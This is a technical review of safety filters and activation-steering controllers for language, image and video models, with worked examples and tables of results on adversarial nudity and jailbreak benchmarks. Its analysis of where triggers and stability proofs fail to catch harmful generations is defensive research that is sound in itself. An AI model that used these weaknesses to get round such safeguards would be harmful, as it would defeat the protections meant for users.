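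Errors can also make a filter too pessimistic. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, and the filter built on that model rejected states from which a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. Huriot and colleagues note that a negative learned value therefore doesn't prove failure is inevitable. A system should still attempt recovery after a late alarm.

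### Safe and unsafe states that look alike

More training cannot help if the hidden representation has lost the information that separates safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this loss by grouping logged steps with similar representations and actions into cells. It defines the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step.

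Suppose one cell holds 60 safe steps, a second holds 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third holds 10 safe and 20 unsafe. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe steps share a cell with an unsafe step. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject the second and third cells entirely to catch all 21 unsafe steps, so it also rejects those 40 safe steps. The same argument proves that any such filter that catches every unsafe step in the data must reject at least the overlapping share of safe steps. A classifier that reads the exact representation can do better within a cell, except when a safe and an unsafe state have identical representations.

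Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on those labels had lower overlap than either a classifier added to the world model or a world model trained partly on safety. It also refused the fewest safe actions under the same limit on missed hazards. BRT-Align's state may have this weakness, since it keeps one layer's activations for one token and discards the rest of what the model has stored about the conversation.

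### The cost of labels and training

Closed-form filters such as LiSeCo need a trained probe and a short formula. A reachability filter also needs whole trajectories that end in failure, and someone has to label them. Automatic labelling is not yet dependable. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether a robot had violated a stated constraint. The most accurate model overall recognised only 56.4% of the violations, so a value function trained on such labels would treat many failures as safe.

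Reusing one filter across agents or constraints reduces the training needed for each. Pandya and colleagues used the same ReGuard model to protect three different driving agents without retraining it. Tabbara and colleagues trained one filter to follow constraints written in plain language, such as "avoid the milk box". In a block-moving task, their filter worked from camera images and reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. The extra training is easier to justify for an agent that has to keep acting than for a chatbot that can stop safely at any point, where a simpler filter may be the better choice.

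## Applying closed-loop safeguards to image and video generators

An image generator can refuse a request as easily as a chatbot can, by returning no picture. Steering is worth the trouble only if the user gets a picture that is safe and still close to the request. Closed-loop safeguards for images do four things at each denoising step, or at selected ones:

1. Measure the evidence of unsafe content in the half-finished image.
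2. Decide whether to act.
3. Choose the direction and size of the push.
4. Add the push to the network's output and let the sampler take its step.

### Guidance away from a fixed concept

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from 2023, is the baseline in most of this work. It builds on classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise in the image twice, with and without the user's prompt. SLD adds a third prediction, for a written description of unsafe content. Two differences matter:

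$$\Delta_{\text{user}} = \epsilon_{\text{user}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{unsafe}} = \epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}$$

The sampler then uses the following noise estimate, in the form given by Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + \omega\,\Delta_{\text{user}} - \gamma \odot \Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

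The number $\omega$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push separately for each element of the image. Since $\gamma$ is above zero only where the generation is heading towards the unsafe concept, SLD responds to the current image. But it uses the same unsafe description for every prompt, both to detect harm and to choose the push.

*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested SLD at four strengths on MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts designed to make generators produce nudity. A picture passed if a vision-language model judged it relevant to the prompt and at most partly nude. Without a safeguard, 23% of pictures passed. SLD raised this to 27% at its weakest setting and 49% at its strongest, so about half still failed. Stronger settings also moved SLD's pictures for ordinary captions further from the unguarded model's. The Fréchet inception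 distance (FID) between the two sets of pictures, which measures how much they differ, rose from 11.1 to 18.5.

### A controller around an existing safeguard

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) keeps a safeguard such as SLD and adds a controller, DSC, that separates detecting harm from correcting it. DSC also works with the safeguard SAFREE, which removes unsafe directions from the prompt's numerical representation. SAFREE analyses the prompt once, so its measurements stay the same throughout denoising.

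At each step, DSC considers a suppressive correction and a balanced one that protects more of the prompt's content. It gives each candidate three main scores:

- Pressure measures how well the correction's direction agrees with the current evidence of harm.
- Preservation measures how well the correction fits the evidence of what the prompt legitimately asks for.
- Overlap measures how far the direction to suppress coincides with the direction to preserve.

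The first two scores are $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, and overlap is the larger of $\cos\theta$ and zero. DSC discards candidates with too little preservation or too much overlap, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest pressure. Suppose the suppressive correction has a pressure of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.5, the balanced one has a pressure of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.2, and both preserve enough. With an overlap limit of 0.3, DSC picks the balanced correction. With a limit of 0.1, it picks neither and uses the original safeguard for that step.

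This rule checks preservation before harm. If harmful and harmless content are so mixed that both candidates fail, DSC adds nothing, even though it was designed for such mixtures. This was uncommon on MMA-Diffusion, where DSC's own corrections accounted for most steps.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of adversarial prompts. An attack counted as successful if NudeNet, a nudity detector, gave the picture a score above 0.6. For pictures generated from ordinary captions, FID measured their distance from a reference set, and the CLIP score measured how well each picture matched its caption.

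| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell attacks | UnlearnDiff attacks | MMA-Diffusion attacks | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

DSC made both safeguards much more effective and added only 3% to SAFREE's running time. On prompts covering seven categories of harm, including violence and self-harm, adding DSC to SAFREE also reduced the average rate of inappropriate images from 15.3% to 8.8%.

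SAFREE with DSC had a better FID score than the unguarded model. A safeguard that left harmless pictures alone would have scored the same as the unguarded model, so the difference suggests that DSC also changes pictures that contain nothing to suppress. The lower CLIP scores show that these pictures match their captions slightly less well.

The paper also tests replacing each of DSC's five stages in turn with SAFREE's default behaviour. Attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%, so replacing any one stage eliminated more than half of the improvement. Replacing the stage that controls the strength of the correction and when it is released caused the largest increase.

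### Learning how strongly to push

The designer chooses DSC's scores and thresholds. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) instead train a small network to set the strength and keep the image generator frozen. At regular intervals, the network chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. The sampler then subtracts $\kappa\,a\,d$ from its noise estimate, where $\kappa$ is a fixed factor and $d$ is the direction to suppress.

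A rule sets each element of $d$ separately. If $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ is 0.4 and $\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 0.3, both push the same way, and $d$ takes the smaller value, 0.3. If $\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is −0.3 instead, the prompt is pushing away from the unsafe concept, and $d$ is zero. It is also zero if the magnitude of $\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is below 0.05.

Agreement in sign is a weak test because two unrelated directions agree at about half of their elements by chance. A harmless prompt can therefore still produce a large $d$, which can distort the image unless the network has learned to output an $a$ close to zero.

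At each intervention, training rewards the network for lowering a harm score and penalises $a^2$ and the squared distance from where the image would otherwise have been. At the end, it adds a reward for an image that is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt. The intermediate rewards matter because a single score for the finished image would not show which interventions had helped. The weight on harm in these rewards grows towards the end of generation, which could train the network to intervene late, although the final reward also gives credit to useful early interventions.

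Han and Lee report that the method outperforms existing safeguards on both standard and adversarial prompts while preserving quality. The reward for the finished picture includes scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, so a convincing test should use a different evaluator. The network receives only summary statistics of the image, such as the average and spread of each channel. It can learn how strongly to act, but the rule for $d$ alone determines where to act.

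### Acting on part of the image

Often only part of an image is harmful. Kil and colleagues' method, ASCG, finds that part using a classifier trained on noisy images. The classifier produces a map of how much each location contributes to its "harmful" score. If the map's average is high enough, ASCG selects the locations with the highest values and pushes them away from the harmful class and towards a safe one. The formula also allows a weaker push everywhere else, so the intervention is strictly local only if the designer sets that weaker push to zero.

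The trigger is also less selective than the description suggests. ASCG uses the bell curve of its training data to convert the average into a value between 0 and 1, and acts when that value is above 0.1. It therefore acts on an image unless the image's score is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the training average. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would act on about 90% of the training images.

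The table shows the share of pictures that the vision-language model judged relevant and at most partly nude. FID here measures the distance from the unguarded model's pictures, so these values are not comparable with those in the DSC table. SDD retrains the generator.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 21.5% | 22.8% | |
| SLD, strongest setting | 87.3% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 18.5 |
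| ASCG | 88.7% | 83.5% | 59.0% | 10.0 |
| SAFREE | 90.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 9.0 |
| SAFREE with ASCG | 91.5% | 87.3% | 79.9% | 12.3 |
| SDD | 90.8% | 88.6% | 81.3% | 4.7 |

ASCG is clearly better than SLD, but it changed harmless pictures slightly more than SAFREE did, even though it is meant to act only when necessary. The paper reports that ASCG combined with SAFREE has the highest success rate on every benchmark, which is true only if retrained models are left out. SDD, a retrained model, did better on two of the three benchmarks and changed harmless pictures far less.

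The choice of method also depends on whether partial nudity is acceptable. On MMA-Diffusion, only 16% of ASCG's pictures were fully safe, and 41% were fully explicit. An operator who forbids even partial nudity would prefer SAFREE, which produced fully safe pictures 55% of the time.

Choosing when and where to push seems to help. On Ring-A-Bell, 64.6% of pictures passed when ASCG pushed the whole image at every step. The trigger alone raised this to 67.1%, the map of locations alone to 74.7%, and both together to 83.5%. However, the map has its own strength setting for the marked region, so part of the gain may come from pushing harder there.

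### What sets off the safeguard

ASCG's classifier reads the noisy image directly, which is fast and works at every noise level. However, it can detect only the kinds of harm it was trained on, and ASCG's experiments cover only nudity. The classifier also determines which way ASCG pushes the image, so this limitation affects both detection and correction.

EBSG, the method in the other paper by Kil and colleagues, needs no classifier. It turns on once the angle between $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is small enough, and stays on until the picture is finished. This prevents the safeguard from switching on and off, but it also means the safeguard stays on after a false alarm.

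The angle shows what the prompt is adding to the image, which can differ from what the image already contains. If a nude figure has already formed, the predictions with and without the prompt may be nearly identical, and the difference between them is then too small for the angle to be informative. EBSG also stores example pictures to catch prompts that describe harm through metaphors, but it uses them only to locate the harm after the trigger has fired, and the trigger relies on keywords.

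A third option is to examine the network's prediction of the clean image. T2S2, the method in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026), compares this prediction with a library of prohibited concepts. If the similarity to any concept exceeds 0.19, T2S2 adjusts the numerical form of the prompt and restarts from the same noise. It repeats this up to three or five times, depending on the computing budget.

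T2S2 reacts to the image as it forms, even if the prompt looks innocent. But early predictions are blurred and may not show the harm. By default, T2S2 checks for violations only in the first ten steps, so it would miss harm that becomes visible later.

| Trigger | Example | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the noisy image | ASCG | Harms absent from its training data |
| Angle between guidance directions | EBSG | Harm already in the image, or unlike the keywords |
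| Predicted clean image | T2S2 | Late details, and concepts outside its library |

All three can also miss a harmful picture whose parts are harmless on their own. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Muslim person shown near explosives, where the combination creates the stereotype. Its safeguard stores such combinations in a graph of concepts, together with neutral alternatives.

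### Checking too early or too late

TIDIER first looks for harmful combinations in the prompt and prepares a repaired version, but starts generating from the original. It checks the picture once, at step 46 of 50. If the picture resembles harmful examples too closely, TIDIER goes back to step 18 and continues with the repaired prompt. It can also blend in a little of a neutral reference picture, everywhere or only in the affected region.

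Kaippilly Mana and colleagues varied the time of the check. The last column is a measure of how much the repair changed the picture.

| Step of the check | Harmful pictures detected | Successful repairs | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 49% | 0.17 |
| 42 | 80% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 44 | 88% | 76% | 0.24 |
| 46 | 93% | 79% | 0.25 |
| 47 | 94% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 48 | 95% | 74% | 0.35 |

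A check at step 40 misses almost a third of the harmful pictures. A check at step 48 finds nearly all of them, but fewer repairs succeed and they change the picture more. The paper says repairs work less well after a late check because too little of the process remains for a correction. This cannot be the whole reason, because every repair restarts from step 18 and has the same 32 steps left.

A more likely cause is that TIDIER, according to the paper's formula, reconstructs the earlier state from the image at the time of the check. A more finished image may carry more of the harmful content into that state. Saving the state at step 18 could avoid this problem.

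The low detection rate at step 40 may also be partly specific to TIDIER. Its formulas convert the noisy image into a preview, while T2S2 uses the predicted clean image, which should show the content sooner. A designer should therefore repeat this sweep for each trigger instead of copying the figure of 46.

The success of a repair also depends on how far back the rewind goes. Repairs succeeded 62% of the time from step 10, 79% from step 18, 80% from step 22 and 74% from step 26. Critical windows would explain why restarting late works less well, since the subject is already settled by then, but not why restarting from step 10 works worst, since the picture should be easier to change at that point.

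Going back with a repaired prompt lowered TIDIER's own harm score only from 0.86 to 0.62. Blending the neutral picture into the whole image lowered it to 0.33. Limiting the blend to an average of 28% of the image lowered it to 0.31 and changed the picture less (0.25 instead of 0.34). This is further evidence for local correction.

The benefit was smaller when measured with a separate classifier. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the toxicity score was 0.31 without a safeguard, 0.24 with prompt repair alone and 0.21 with the full method, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the prompt.

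The check adds 2% to SDXL's running time, and a repair raises the time from 16 to 28 seconds. If one picture in 20 needs a repair, running time increases by about 6% on average.

### LQR for video in 64 dimensions

A controller doesn't need a trigger if its push shrinks to zero as the error does. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a controller, LA-LQR, for text-to-video models. LA-LQR applies the method of Activation-LQR, but video models are far too large for the original calculation. For a 41-frame clip, the video model Wan 2.1 has 87.9 million activations at each layer, so a single Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of activations, would take up more than 30 petabytes.

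LA-LQR reduces the problem in four stages:

1. Run the model on 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the feature to control, such as the same couple in the same room, clothed in one and naked in the other.
2. Subtract the activations within each pair, at every layer and denoising step.
3. Find the 64 directions that best capture these differences, using one set of directions for each group of neighbouring layers.
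4. Calculate how a small change along each of the 64 directions affects the 64 directions at the next layer.

The last stage produces a 64-by-64 matrix without forming the full Jacobian. Each set of directions still takes about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the 12 sets for Wan's three groups of layers and four denoising steps would need about 135 gigabytes.

LA-LQR treats all layers and denoising steps as one chain, linked by the sampler's updates, so its plan covers the whole generation rather than a single pass through the network, as in Activation-LQR. Wan has 40 layers and runs for four steps, so the controller can push at 160 places. At each one, it applies Activation-LQR's formula to the 64 reduced activations and adds the resulting push to the representation of every word in the prompt.

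As in Activation-LQR, the gain varies by layer, but here it depends on the remaining denoising steps as well as the remaining layers. The same error can therefore produce a large push at one layer and a small one at another, or pushes in different directions. Hong and colleagues do not report the size of the gains, so the results don't show which layers or steps matter most.

In the paper's equations, a push to the prompt's representation stays there for all later layers, but the linear model seems to include only its effect on the next one. Feedback can correct some of the resulting error.

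A controller that tracks the reduced activations perfectly could still miss its target in the full ones. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the feature in the full activations and $\beta^z$ its strength in the reduced ones. If the 64 directions keep a share $\rho$ of the squared length of the average difference between the prompts, then

$$\beta = \sqrt{\rho}\,\beta^z + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the part of the measurement that the reduction discards. The designer estimates this part as $\bar\eta$ and sets the reduced target $\beta^{z*}$ to $(\beta^* - \bar\eta)/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\beta^*$ is the target for the full activations. The error is then limited by

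$$|\beta - \beta^*| \le \sqrt{\rho}\;|\beta^z - \beta^{z*}| + |\eta - \bar\eta|$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.81$, the full target is 9 and $\bar\eta = 0.9$. The reduced target is also 9. If the controller misses it by 0.5 and the discarded part is actually 1.4 instead of the assumed 0.9, the full error is at most $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95$. Feedback can reduce the first term but not the second, because the controller does not measure what the reduction discards. A prompt that expresses the harm in an unusual way could make the second term large.

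Hong and colleagues tested LA-LQR on Wan with five categories of harmful prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the videos. The similarity score measures how closely descriptions of the steered and unsteered videos match, with 1 being the closest match.

| Category | Violations, no safeguard | Violations, SAFREE | Violations, LA-LQR | Similarity (SAFREE, LA-LQR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 71.0% | 51.5% | 37.0% | 0.67, 0.67 |
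| Pornography | 50.0% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 0.62, 0.59 |
| Gore | 42.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% | 0.69, 0.41 |
| Public figures | 10.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.68, 0.66 |
| Dangerous sequences of actions | 10.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 0.69, 0.73 |

LA-LQR had the fewest violations in every category. Its videos stayed as close to the originals as SAFREE's did for copyright, but it changed them much more for gore. The paper attributes the low similarity to the removal of harmful content, which is plausible, since a safe video should differ from a gory one. But all the prompts were harmful, so the test does not show how much LA-LQR would alter a harmless video.

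The quality scores don't settle this either. One of them measures whether the subject looks the same throughout the video, and a high score is easier to get when little moves. On a second model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, steering away from animal abuse raised this score from 0.951 to 0.975, while the share of videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%.

LA-LQR reduced the average violation rate on HunyuanVideo from 31.5% to 12.2% across five categories. It eliminated sexual and racist content, but 24% of the terrorism prompts still produced violations, compared with 16% for a method that edits the model's weights.

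The controller also needs separate setup for each kind of harm. Each category had its own pairs of prompts, and the penalty on pushes ranged from 250 on HunyuanVideo to 75,000 on Wan. An operator who cannot predict which harm a prompt will produce would have to choose between controllers during generation or run several together.

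## Judging what a stability proof covers

Papers on steering often include a proof that the controlled system is stable. The proof applies to the paper's equations, which a real network follows only approximately, so a designer has to work out how much of the network's actual generation process the proof covers.

### Stability, Lyapunov functions and contraction

A target is stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if those trajectories also converge to it. For example, a target is asymptotically stable if the error follows $e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k$, because an error of 1 shrinks to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards zero.

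Nobody can solve the equations of a whole network in this way, but a Lyapunov function can prove stability without a solution. The function $V(e)$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Here $V = e^2$ works, because each step multiplies it by 0.64. The terminal conditions for short planning horizons use the total cost of the plan as the Lyapunov function.

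A system contracts if each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1, which is 0.8 in this example. Two generations that start from different states therefore end up on almost the same path.

Real systems also have disturbances. If these add at most $w$ to the error at each step, the error in this example eventually settles to at most $w/(1 - 0.8) = 5w$. Engineers call this input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance causes a bounded error that shrinks as the disturbance shrinks.

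### Why proofs from linear models are local

Most proofs about nonlinear systems replace the true update with a straight-line approximation near the target. Suppose the true error follows

$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + 0.2\,e_k^2$$

Near zero the squared term is negligible, and dropping it gives the system above, which is stable from any starting error. In the true system, an error of 0.9 shrinks to 0.88 and then 0.86, but an error of 1.2 grows to 1.25 and then 1.31. The boundary is at 1, where the error stays constant.

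| | Linear approximation | True system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting errors that die out | All | Between −5 and 1 |
| Range in which any two states move closer together | All | Between −4.5 and 0.5 |
| Largest steady upward disturbance that leaves the error bounded | Any size | 0.05 |

A system can also be stable without being contracting. Errors of 0.8 and 0.9 both shrink towards zero, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.114 after one step.

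The last row matters most in practice. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the error will settle at 0.5. In the true system, the error rises by at least 0.05 at every step, so it never settles. This failure can't be detected from the approximation alone, because the approximation leaves out the squared term, which determines where it fails.

### Activation-LQR's bound on the tracking error

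Skifstad and colleagues keep the squared term in their analysis of Activation-LQR. Their reference is the path formed by the average activations of benign prompts, layer by layer. If $\delta_k$ is the difference between the current activations and this path at layer $k$, then

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\right)$$

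The matrix $\Phi_{k,i}$ carries an error from layer $i$ to layer $k$ with the controller running, and $L_i$ measures how strongly layer $i$ curves. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is needed because the average activations at each layer do not form a sequence that the network would produce by itself. For example, if a layer squared its input, inputs of 1 and 3 would give outputs that average 5, but the average input of 2 would give 4.

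If the controlled layers shrink errors by a factor of 0.8, with $L_i = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_i = 0$, the bound follows the equation of the previous example exactly. It shrinks if it starts at 0.9 and grows if it starts at 1.2. When the bound grows, the theorem no longer gives a useful limit on the error, though the error may not grow.

The theorem assumes that the layers are smooth and that the controller applies $u_k = -K_k\delta_k$, which responds to the whole difference from the reference. The controller that reduced toxicity in the steering experiments responds only to the strength of one feature, so the theorem's bound doesn't cover it. Suppose the difference has two components that grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.1 per layer, and the gains are 0.6 and 0.5. The theorem's controller multiplies both components by 0.6 at each layer. A controller that measures only the first leaves the second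 growing, and after ten layers it is 2.6 times as large.

A corollary bounds the error in the feature itself, but its proof requires the reference path to be exactly at the setpoint $\lambda\mu_k$ in every layer. The average benign activations may not meet this condition.

To check the main bound on Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues had the controller follow sampled reference paths from random prompts. They calculated the curvature $L_i$ implied by each run and used the largest value at each layer. The bound held at every layer in ten runs. However, the largest value in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, so the calculated bound is only an estimate. If the ten runs were among those used to estimate the curvature, the bound would hold for them automatically. Even if they were separate, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Skifstad and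 colleagues point to statistical methods that would deliberately overestimate $L_i$, which would make the check more convincing.

The bound became looser, and therefore less informative, on jailbreak prompts, which matter most for safety. It also became looser in other hard cases, such as a Japanese prompt with a reference path from a prompt about code.

### PID Steering's steady-state error

Nguyen and colleagues analyse the average error $\bar e(k)$ between pairs of desired and undesired prompts at layer $k$. After replacing each layer with its linear approximation, they obtain

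$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\bar e(k) - \bar A(k)\,u(k) + w(k)$$

where $\bar A(k)$ is the average Jacobian. The disturbance $w(k)$ appears because layers respond differently to different prompts.

If $\bar A$ is the number 0.8 and $w$ is always 0.1, proportional control alone leaves an error of

$$\frac{w}{1 - \bar A(1 - K_p)}$$

which is 0.23 for $K_p = 0.3$, 0.10 for $K_p = 1$ and 0.06 for $K_p = 2$. Above $K_p = 2.25$ the system becomes unstable.

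For the integral term, let $M$ be the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a change, and let $q$ be the largest factor once proportional control is running. The paper's condition for stability is

$$q + M K_i < 1$$

If some layer can stretch a change fivefold, the stability condition requires $K_p$ to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and $K_i$ to stay below 0.2 even at the best $K_p$. The paper's experiments include $K_p = 0$, where the condition holds only if every layer shrinks every change.

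As stated, the condition isn't sufficient, because it restricts the size of the layer's response but not its sign. With $\bar A = -0.5$, $K_p = 0.3$ and $K_i = 0.1$, $q + MK_i = 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40$, well below 1. But this layer reverses every push, so the integral term drives the error the wrong way, and the error eventually grows by 3.6% per layer. Transformer layers add their input to their output, which makes a reversal unlikely in most directions, but a proof would have to rule it out.

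When the loop is stable, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions a push can affect. Two other theorems cover the derivative term. The first shows that some positive $K_d$ preserves stability but doesn't give a usable value. According to the second, the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot. In the earlier PID example, setting $K_d = 0.1$ moved the first value below zero closer to zero (from −0.022 to −0.015) but made the lowest point deeper (from −0.043 to −0.051). The second theorem's conclusion therefore cannot hold in general if "overshoot" means the lowest point.

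The choice of state, an average error across prompts, limits all these results. The average can be zero even when every prompt is badly off, as with two prompts whose errors are +3 and −3. The disturbance also depends on how the individual errors differ from their average, so assuming that it stays bounded assumes part of what an operator would want to prove.

The earlier error plots, for an untrained 150-layer network and Qwen2.5-3B, fit the predictions, but they show only the part of the average error that still pointed in its original direction. An error that turned in another direction would disappear from the plots. "Steady state" also describes behavior after very many steps, and Qwen2.5-3B has only 36 layers.

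### A stability condition for the feedback gate

The November 2026 work by Eshraghi and colleagues moves the proof to the token clock. Their gate, CLABS, is more likely to steer a token when the text is poorly aligned with the desired behaviour. They assume that the alignment $s_t$ follows

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\,s_t + (1-\phi)\,s_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

Here $s_0$ is the average level without steering, $\phi$ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token, and $g$ is the effect of steering a token. The number $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_t$ is noise with an average of zero. If $\beta$ is the weight of the newest error in the gate's running average, the loop is stable when

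$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\phi = 0.6$ and $g = 0.4$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and the gains from the earlier discussion of CLABS, $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$, the first expression is 0.2. The second is 0.08, far below its limit of 10.8, so the proportional gain is the one that needs checking. Under these conditions, the average error converges to a fixed, nonzero value and the error's variance stays bounded. In this example, the memory term makes that value only 9% smaller than it would be with proportional control alone.

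A gate that never steers also meets the condition. The assumption that $\phi$ is below 1 means the text returns to its usual alignment by itself after a deviation, which rules out the runaway growth of the toy risk score. The theorem shows that feedback will not destabilise a system that was already stable, which is useful to know but gives little evidence of safety.

The proof also requires the steering probability to stay strictly between 0 and 1, so it no longer applies once a strong attack makes the gate steer every token. In this example, steering every token raises the average alignment by $g/(1-\phi) = 1$ standard deviation. If a jailbreak has lowered $s_0$ to −2, the gate can raise the average only to −1.

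Eshraghi and colleagues call the theorem a certificate for the linear approximation, "not a worst-case guarantee for the full nonlinear decoding process", and assess behaviour separately. The algorithm also adjusts the activations after each push to preserve their length, a step the linear equation leaves out. To use the condition, an operator would have to estimate $\phi$ and $g$ for the model, perhaps by steering random tokens and measuring the response.

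### Protecting the last token by steering the first

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, by Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, treats depth as continuous time, so each token's activations move smoothly across a curved surface. It does not linearise the layers. The operator places an extra token before the prompt and controls that token's velocity $u$, while the network determines how the other tokens move.

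The quantity to protect is $b = \gamma - \text{toxicity}$, where $\gamma$ is the highest permitted toxicity score. The value of $b$ depends on the last token's activations, because the model predicts the next token from them. A push on the first token moves that token immediately, but it moves the last token only later, after attention has changed the last token's velocity. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator changes the car's acceleration at once but its position only later.

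The ordinary barrier condition limits the rate of change $\dot b$, which the input cannot alter directly. The paper therefore uses a second-order condition. In its simplest form, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$, it is

$$b_1 = \dot b + \alpha\,b, \qquad \dot b_1 \ge -\alpha_1 b_1$$

The input does affect $\dot b_1$. If both $b$ and $b_1$ start non-negative and the controller enforces the condition, both stay non-negative. With $\alpha = 1$, a state at $b = 0.5$ with $\dot b = -0.3$ has $b_1 = 0.2$, so the guarantee covers it. At the same $b$ with $\dot b = -0.6$, $b_1$ is −0.1. That state is still safe, but it is approaching the boundary too fast for the guarantee to apply.

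An input that satisfies the condition always exists if two assumptions hold. The toxicity score must have a non-zero slope near and beyond the boundary, and the first token must be able to change the last token's velocity in every direction. The paper proves that, at any given state and time, almost every choice of network weights gives the first token this ability.

Even if control works for almost every weight at each state, any given weight may still fail at some state. Suppose the weight and the state both lie between 0 and 1, and control fails when they are equal. Every weight then fails at the state equal to it, even though only one weight fails at each state. A trajectory passes through many states, so an operator has to check the model's actual weights over the whole region where it will run.

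A controller that can move the last token may still have little influence over it. In the paper's formula, the first token's influence depends, in every attention head, on the share of attention that the last token gives to the first. If attention were spread evenly over a 10,000-token prompt, that share would be 0.0001, and the controller would need enormous inputs. The proof allows them because it sets no limit on input size. The paper doesn't design a controller or run an experiment.

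### Barrier Lyapunov control

In October 2026, Singh and colleagues extended this work to keep the state a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin:

$$V(b) = \log\frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.41 at $b = 0.3$, 0.69 at $b = 0.2$ and 2.40 at $b = 0.11$. The designer chooses a desired clearance $b_c$ above the margin, and the controller makes $V$ fall towards $V(b_c)$ whenever the state is closer to the boundary than that. A trajectory can reach the margin only if $V$ becomes infinite, so it never does. The theorem guarantees

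$$b(t) \ge \min\big(b(0),\, b_c\big)$$

for as long as the state stays in the region where the assumptions hold.

The proof also covers only prompts whose starting state meets a condition. With $b_c = 0.3$ and the recovery rate in the paper's simulation, a prompt that starts at 0.2 is covered only if its clearance is already rising by at least 0.115 per unit of time, while one that starts at 0.4 is covered even if its clearance is falling by up to 0.28. The paper leaves open what to do with prompts that fail this test, and hostile prompts may well fail it.

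Oddly, Singh and colleagues also exclude the least toxic states from the certified region. The score has no slope at those states, so the controller loses its influence and the required correction can become infinitely large. The proof requires that the toxicity classifier be smooth, which many real classifiers are not, and that control inputs have no size limit.

The simulation has two tokens, each moving on a circle, and one attention head. The safety score is a simple formula for the second token's distance from a safe direction.

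| | Earlier barrier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed it with no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed it with a disturbance of up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed it with a disturbance of up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Root-mean-square input | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter stayed much further from the boundary, but its inputs were 56 times as large. It also violated its own margin in two of the 150 undisturbed runs (1.3%). Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps caused this, because the required correction changes very rapidly near the margin. They leave a run with smaller steps to future work, although it should take little compute for a two-token model.

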